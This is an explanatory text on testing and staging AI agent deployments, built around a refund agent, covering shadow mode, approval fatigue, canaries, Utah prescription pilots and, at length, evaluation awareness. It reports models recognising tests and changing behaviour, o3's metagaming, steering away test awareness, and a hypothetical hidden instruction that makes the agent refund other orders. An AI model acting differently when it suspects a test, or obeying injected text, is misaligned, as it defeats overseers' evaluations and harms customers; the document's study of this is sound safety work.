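Researchers know a version of this problem from training. Qi and colleagues note that an agent which learns only from logged cases avoids the dangers of live practice, but may behave unpredictably if real use differs even slightly from the log. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how far errors can multiply when a machine learns by imitating people. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2% of the situations that staff create, and a case takes ten decisions. If its mistakes have no lasting effect, it makes

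10 × 0.02 = 0.2

mistakes per case on average. At worst, one mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and every later decision is wrong too. The chance that this has happened by decision *k* is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, and the sum of these chances over ten decisions is about 1.04 mistakes per case. That is five times as many, yet both agents would get the same score in a shadow deployment that resets their history at each turn.

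### What shadowing does well in cars

Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new cars would run self-driving software in "shadow mode". While a person drove, the software would work out what it would have done, and Tesla would compare that with what the driver did. In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the company had used this method with a neural network that predicted whether a car in the next lane was about to cut in, and had collected the cases it got wrong from customers' cars.

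Predicting another driver's decision is close to an ideal task for shadowing, because the decision doesn't depend on the prediction and the right answer is known within seconds. Emergency braking also suits shadowing fairly well. If the software would have braked hard and the driver carried on without trouble, the software probably raised a false alarm. Steering is harder to test this way because, if the software would have turned and the driver didn't, the camera shows only the view from the driver's path.

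Engineers can continue such a case in simulation, as Waymo does when it estimates what a car would have done if the test driver hadn't taken over. The shop could continue the conversation with a simulated Ana from the first disagreement. But simulated customers are too helpful, so the simulated part would be weaker evidence than the real conversation before it.

Shadowing is therefore a good test of single decisions, such as whether an email is a refund request or whether a completed file justifies a refund. It is also a fair test of the agent's first decision in a long case, because the real case has not yet diverged from the one the agent would have produced. To test later decisions, the shop needs to let the agent's actions reach the customer.

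### When a person approves each action

In approval mode, the agent proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it before the software carries it out. Ana now receives the request for a photograph and answers it. The loop stays closed as long as the person keeps accepting the agent's actions, and a careful reviewer can stop a bad refund.

But reviewers often aren't careful. Much of the evidence comes from programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which ask permission to change files or run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

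That figure alone proves little, since most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%, according to Anthropic figures relayed by the developer site Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while arguing for its classifier, but the drop within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

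People did better in a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the software asked participants about actions as they came up, they approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. Letting people write their own permission rules in advance didn't help. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who only answered prompts. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

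The two catch rates, roughly 14% and 60%, are too far apart for the shop to borrow either. It can measure its own by planting errors, much as engineers inject faults. Suppose the reviewers see 950 real proposals and 50 deliberately wrong ones, which the refund tool will refuse even if a reviewer approves them. The reviewers reject 30 of the planted errors and 12 of the real proposals, all 12 with good reason. They catch 60% of errors, so the agent's real total is about

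12 / 0.6 = 20

and about eight wrong refunds went out. Without the planted errors, the shop would have seen an approval rate of almost 99% and might have concluded that the agent was ready. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Approval rates can mislead in another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. A company that removes the reviewer after 500 approvals in a row may be relying on approvals that a bored reviewer gave without checking the work carefully.

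The prompt's contents also matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it named a script but didn't show what the script would do to the files. A prompt that reads "issue_refund, 1042, 60.00" has the same fault. The reviewer needs Ana's email, the order, earlier refunds and the owner of the destination account on one screen.

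Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that people read plans properly but approve single prompts with little attention. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. Still, it seems sensible for the refund agent to submit one complete proposal per case instead of interrupting the reviewer at every look-up.

The shop can also have the reviewer check fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. It blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the refund agent, the filter could block any payment to an account that belongs to another customer, allow order look-ups and leave refunds to the reviewer. However, the reviewer won't see any action that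 the filter wrongly allows.

### Canary release

In a canary release, a new version handles a small, bounded share of real work before the shop uses it widely. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund emails a day and sends a random 1% to the agent, which now acts without approval. After 30 days, the agent would have handled 300 cases. If it made no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 1%.

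Random selection lets the shop compare the agent with staff on similar cases. If staff give the agent only simple cases, the comparison is unfair and the result won't hold when the agent gets the rest. Payment disputes can also arrive late, so the shop should wait before it counts a case as undisputed.

On an ordinary website, sending 1% of visitors to a new version limits most of the harm to those visitors. Restricting the share of emails sent to an agent with tools limits harm poorly, because one email with a hidden instruction could make the agent refund five other orders from customers who never wrote to the canary version. The shop also needs a limit on the refund tool itself, say $1,000 a day in total, enforced by software that the agent can't change.

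*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists other limits, including which customers the agent serves, which tools it has and how many calls it may make. The framework is for agents that propose changes to themselves, but most of its advice on release applies to any agent. As at any gate, the team should fix its criteria in advance and give someone the authority to stop. The agent must not change itself during the trial. For agents that can change records, Lonkar suggests that a shadow or approval mode may be more suitable than a live canary. This is a good reason for the shop to use both modes before a canary, though Lonkar has tested the framework's statistics only in simulation, not on a real agent.

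The framework also deals with slow decline. Suppose the shop accepts a new version if it resolves at most one percentage point fewer cases than the current one. After ten updates, the agent could be ten points worse even though every update passed. Lonkar therefore also compares each version with a fixed reference version. Replacing that reference requires a separate test, and the running total of permitted losses is visible.

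### Why restoring the old version is not enough

If the canary goes wrong, the shop can do a rollback, which means having staff or an earlier version of the agent handle all emails again. A rollback often ends the problem for a program that only displays information, but it doesn't recover money the refund agent sent to the wrong account or take Ana's address back from a stranger.

The shop then needs what Lonkar calls compensating actions, which are new actions that try to make up for the old ones. It can ask the bank to return a payment, though the recipient may have spent it, and apologising for a leaked address won't make the stranger forget it. If the withdrawn version promised a customer a free kettle, the restored version will have to answer an email about a promise it would never have made. The shadow agent has the same problem, but here a real customer is waiting for the reply.

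A rollback can also be incomplete inside the shop. If the new version saved a note that "customer 88 never needs to prove damage", the old version may read and act on it. Lonkar therefore recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that the team tests beforehand. It should cover the agent's memory, its tools and any changes to its record format.

It is often better to make an action reversible in the first place. If the shop holds each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment service, a rollback within that hour can cancel it. Replies are harder to delay because customers are waiting for them, so they may need approval for longer than small refunds do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This would help reviewers focus on actions where a mistake would be permanent.

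### AI prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the American company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan. The programme goes through several of the steps above with real patients. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), it has three stages:

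1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a person.

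To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. So the criteria are fixed in advance, and someone outside the company can withhold approval.

By the rule of three, if 100 patients were treated without a bad prescription, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad prescriptions would be 3%. With 500 patients it would be 0.6%, or about one patient in 167. Those bounds are reasonable for treating a mild skin condition but would be alarming for prescribing a drug that can kill.

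The actual criteria are looser in one way, because a requirement of 95% agreement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%. The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is also weak evidence of how the AI would perform on its own, because two physicians had approved each prescription. Such events should be rare with acne creams anyway, so even a mediocre prescriber could treat 500 patients without one.

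Much of the protection comes from limits on what the AI may prescribe. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that any medicine that isn't applied to the skin goes to a clinician, and that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The patients still bear the risk, but they give informed consent, which the shop's customers normally wouldn't. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

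An earlier pilot in Utah has published results from its approval stage. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and a physician checks each one. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Either the first or the second approved 97% of the renewals. This rate is higher partly because getting a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

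According to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, Doctronic reported before the launch that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is one disagreement in 125 cases, compared with one in 11 under live review. The tasks were different, so the drop doesn't measure a reality gap, but the earlier figure would have been a poor guide to the live one.

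Physicians also disagree with each other. Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that is typical, Nolla's 95% threshold may be higher than two good physicians could reach. Nolla's first stage can test this, because two physicians judge every case independently.

Doctronic's AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to a physician, who judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of those cases. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but under the template's fourth rule the tuned system would need its own review, because the 91% figure comes from testing the more cautious version.

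The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, but noted that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

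Oversight will loosen in later stages, but accounts differ on how much. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewers will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Finding no errors among all 1,000 patients would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, while finding none in a 10% sample would leave it at 3%.

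Small samples also often miss rare errors. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong, a 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. Nolla's plan to review every side effect helps, but a patient whose rash the AI has mistaken for acne might not report any.

The refund shop would face the same problem after full release. It could check every refund to a new account and every one above $80, plus a random sample of the rest so that it can still estimate an error rate. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends that reviewers read every step the agent took in each sampled case. They might find that the agent refunded the right $60 only after opening the records of three other people called Ana Ruiz.

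## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A shop that checks a sample of refunds after release sees how its agent behaves in normal use. Tests before release are weaker evidence if the system can recognise them and behaves differently when it does. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them, and only measurements on ordinary roads exposed it.

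### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Regulators used to certify diesel cars only in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers, a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds, and instruments measured the exhaust, including the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that damage people's lungs. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to take portable instruments onto the road instead. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report the results for three cars on five routes in California. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, later identified the models:

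| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not measured | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine usually emits more, and only the laboratory cycle included a cold start, so emissions should have been higher in the laboratory. None of the cars showed a fault code.

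These measurements showed a gap but not its cause, and the BMW's result on hills shows that a high reading alone doesn't prove cheating. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

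Europe was already planning to add road tests to the approval of new cars. ICCT (2014) had compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, with help from members of the European Commission working group preparing the change. In the Real Driving Emissions test, which began in 2017, a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable equipment attached and follows no fixed sequence of speeds. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, but the EU later tightened this. ICCT researchers later analyzed cars built before the change and found suspicious NOx levels, by their own thresholds, in at least 77% of tests and vehicle averages, so Volkswagen was probably not the only offender.

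The remedy worked because the road test measured the same quantity as the laboratory, grams of NOx per kilometre, in conditions that the software could not distinguish from normal use. If the road test had measured something else, nobody could have compared its results with the laboratory's. A second laboratory cycle that the software could also recognise would have produced another clean result.

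### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Suppose the refund agent receives Ana's email with the hidden instruction to refund five other orders. It writes in its reasoning that the shop's records look invented and that this is probably a security test, then ignores the instruction. The testers record a pass, but they don't know what the agent would have done if the records had looked real.

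Researchers can check whether a model recognizes tests by showing it a record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 37 open models, which anyone can download, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. 24 of the models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

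Some of this success came only from recognizing the style of the prompts. When the data also included exam-like prompts from real use and casual prompts from tests, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

A second method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. This is easy, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models they had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They suppressed every detected mention of testing in one model's reasoning, and a 7-point difference in style remained. In a second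 model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

The third method looks inside the model, at the activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, started with 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. If *a* stands for the activations at the last word of a prompt, the difference between the two situations is

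*v* = average over the pairs of [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)]

A probe then measures how far the activations for a new prompt point in the direction of *v*. A low score means the activations resemble those for a test. Researchers can also steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of *v* in its activations while it is writing, and see what changes.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had already found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in one large open model. Heidari and colleagues found the same in all six models they examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best point in each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe barely predicted which answers did. Either the models rarely write what the probe detects, or the probe partly detects the difference in style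 between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Nayan and colleagues cite evidence that probes commonly pick up such differences in style.

### How often models notice

Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In 2025 it published *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a contribution to the developer's report on GPT-5's tests and risks. Apollo reported that GPT-5's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 14% of samples. In 48%, the model reasoned about how the task would be graded. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, mentioned being tested in 10–15% of audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the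 American level within a few months.

By 2026, some models could identify a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo also found such strong awareness of testing in the same model that Apollo cited it as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

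Later figures are harder to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated its awareness of being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but state it less.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 relies on the model's internal activations instead. An investigator with tools for examining them reviews each audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, since an agent that checks an order number twice because it suspects a test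 would count the same as one that drops a plan to steal.

### Does noticing change what they do?

Recognising a test and acting differently because of it are separate abilities. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of detection, behaviour and control across their models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model may be good at spotting tests without behaving differently in them, or it may be bad at spotting them and still react strongly to one word in a prompt.

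In one experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because both introductions lowered compliance, the drop with a grader may not show that models behave better when they are being tested. Perhaps either introduction works as a warning.

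A small experiment with a newer model looks more like the Volkswagen pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task, but the drop is large enough to justify repeating the experiment on many more tasks.

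Models can also behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose helped a lot if the stated purpose was correct and hurt a lot if it was wrong. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

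This may explain why other results conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, while Bharadwaj describes research by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which such statements accompanied inflated safety scores. Both can be right if the effect depends on what a model thinks is being tested. A refund agent might pay Ana despite a fraud warning if it thinks the shop is counting closed complaints, or refuse her a refund she is owed if it thinks the shop is testing its caution. In either case, the shop would not learn how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

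### Written on purpose or acquired in training

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat on tests, so they knew what it did and when, and investigators could look for the code and the people who had ordered it. A model can learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this.

OpenAI researchers studied this in o3, a 2025 reasoning model, during a part of its training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tests. The researchers call the broader habit of reasoning about how work will be scored or monitored "metagaming". It probably grows because thinking about what a grader will check often helps to earn a reward. In the test they examined most closely for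 effects on behavior, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change, although the model had learned to talk about being tested.

Repeating the laboratory cycle a thousand times would not have exposed Volkswagen's cars, and 3,000 clean runs in a test that an agent recognises likewise bound only its failure rate in tests of that kind. The remedy for the cars, testing them on the road, is a weaker model for agents. A few trips were enough because the cars emitted NOx on every kilometre, but an agent may do serious harm only once in 100,000 cases. The error in the cars' laboratory results was also always in the carmaker's favour, whereas testers can't assume they know which way an agent's test results are wrong.

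Training the habit away is also risky. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of that training period and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing such thoughts down, whereas Volkswagen's replacement software could be checked by measuring the exhaust again.

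### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is to remove whatever makes a test look like one, but the details that matter may not be the ones developers would guess. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. For the refund agent, adding 10,000 invented customers might therefore help less than dropping a task that no shop would set, such as asking the agent to consider whether it would steal if nobody were looking.

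Ivanov reports building a set of alignment tests, called LURE, that was indistinguishable from real use. Such a claim is hard to check. A developer can confirm that today's models fail to tell the tests from real use when asked, but a later model may find a cue that today's models missed. A model might also react to a cue that it doesn't report.

Two untested proposals from November 2026 take other approaches. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing descriptions of particular tests and monitoring systems from the text that models learn from. This could make specific tests harder to recognise, but o3's awareness of being tested rose during training on tasks, so filtering the text may not be enough. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest making real use resemble a test, so that a model with bad intentions could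 never be sure it was safe to act on them. But a model that doubts its surroundings are real may take less care with them. In some of the break-ins during security tests in 2026, agents seem to have treated real companies as part of an exercise.

### Altering the model's sense of being tested

If a model internally represents that it is being tested, researchers can try to weaken that signal and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The original test had probably made the model look safer than it was.

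Another possible explanation is that the suppressed features had more than one function. A feature that responds to suspicious content might also help a model recognise a fraudulent email, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour that would not occur in real use. Researchers can check for this by steering with the same strength in random directions. Nayan and colleagues did so in two small models and found that the random changes did not have the same effect. Strong steering can also break a model, and one of the models Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty answers at some settings.

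The best way to check whether steering works is to try it on a model whose behaviour in tests and with real users is already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave in the test as it did with real users. This shows that steering can work, at least when researchers have trained the difference into the model themselves. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from another company doesn't have.

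### Tests built from real traffic

The nearest counterpart of the road test starts from what users have actually written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version, which OpenAI piloted before releasing GPT-5.4:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove personal details.
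2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model, with fixed instructions, to count each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations, and compare.

The last step supplies what made the road test useful, because it measures the same quantity in both places. The team also checked whether the two were hard to tell apart. It asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use:

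| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Simulated from real use | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It recognised traditional tests largely from obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Yet for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many did. The worst error was a forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something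 in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences remained even though the model did not single out the simulated conversations as tests.

Agents are harder to test realistically because their next step depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had done with the company's coding agent. They then showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. With the basic imitation, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool replies and read-only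 network services.

Outsiders don't have this traffic. When the team repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check of a chatbot, but nobody has shown that this approach works for agents.

The refund shop has its own emails, so it could test each new version on last month's cases before a shadow deployment with live ones. These tests would still miss rare dangers. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and a month of ordinary mail may not include a single hidden instruction. For this reason, OpenAI still prefers traditional tests for risks that are rare but severe. The shop could compromise by inserting a hidden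 instruction into a real customer's email and changing nothing else. It would then need to check whether a model identifies the altered emails as tests more often than the unaltered ones.

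## What else about AI agents does not fit the template?

AI agents differ from conventional control software in five ways besides sometimes recognising tests. They take requests that nobody specified in advance, they may handle the same case differently each time, and text they read can change what they try to do. A small change to an agent can alter its behaviour in unrelated tasks, and many copies of an agent can make the same mistake before anyone responds.

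### Requests that nobody specified

Engineers can write down most of what an emergency braking system should do, and its operational design domain lists the speeds, roads and weather in which it should work. Most tests therefore have a known right answer.

The refund agent has a written policy, but its customers can ask for anything. Ana might write that her kettle arrived broken, that she is moving abroad on Friday, and that she would accept a toaster instead if it came by Thursday. A refund, an exchange and a transfer to staff could all be acceptable, so testers can't write down one expected answer to compare with the agent's. Huo and colleagues call this the test oracle problem. They add that there is no accepted measure of how much testing is enough, so agents have no counterpart to MC/DC.

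A good result on one kind of request is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks with simulated customers and working databases. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks, which include refunds, but in only 8.3% of attempts at car insurance tasks.

The best reply is to narrow what the agent is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for all AI systems. Khlaaf argues that without one, evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents from domain-specific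 ones, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. The refund agent is domain-specific as long as it has no web browser or command line.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, have drafted a detailed version for banks. Their domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. A bank would add how much the agent does without a person, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. The result is a claim that a test can refute. The shop's version might read:

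- The agent handles refund requests in English for domestic orders delivered in the last 90 days.
- It pays at most $100 per order, and only to the card that the customer used.
- It sends everything else to a person.

Testers could try to refute this with an email in Spanish or an order from last year. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes giving each deployment a similar profile that states what the agent is authorised to do.

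The boundary is harder to enforce than a car's. A car can compare its position with a map, but deciding whether Ana's message is a refund request at all usually takes a language model. This matters because acting outside the domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on it, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). The shop can at least use ordinary code to check the country, the delivery date and the amount.

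Khlaaf also separates what a system should achieve from the harm it must not cause. This helps with open-ended requests, because the shop can check every run against a short list of forbidden actions even though nobody can list every good reply to Ana.

### Passing once and passing every time

Conventional control code should produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so engineers learn little from repeating a purely software test. But a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Developers can turn this randomness off, but answers may still vary because the computers running the model group requests differently from moment to moment, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model picks. An agent can therefore pass a test and later fail the same test, even though nobody has changed the agent.

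One measure of this is the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of *k* attempts at the same task, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses as its starting point. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, that chance is

*p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 95% chance, it would have to succeed 99.4% of the time.

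Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent tends to find the same tasks hard each time. An erratic agent with a 90% chance of success on every case has the same average as a predictable one that always handles 90% of cases correctly and always fails the rest. But the erratic agent succeeds on all eight attempts in only 43% of cases, compared with 90% for the predictable one. The shop would much prefer the predictable agent, because the shop can find the kinds of case that fail and send them to staff.

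The measure comes from τ-bench. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the benchmark's long conversations also show how errors build up from turn to turn. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 2%.

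In the tests on 507 business tasks, each model made 20 attempts at each task. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Model | Success in single attempts | Success on all 20 attempts | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | about 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | about 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | about 48% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the predictable agent. A gate based only on the average could not distinguish them. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, which wrote new replies on each attempt. The scoring was also strict, since one missing or extra change to the database counted as a failure.

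About 80% of failures, averaged across the models, occurred when an agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful look-up. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Injecting faults with mocked tools is an easy way to find this weakness before an agent reaches real customers.

Consistency is useful only if the agent is right. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. Its results on another group of 18 tasks were more consistent, but only because it failed every attempt.

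Models' answers vary somewhat even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The test uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The questions also involve no tools. But 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about images, which matters for the refund agent because it may have to read an order number from a photograph.

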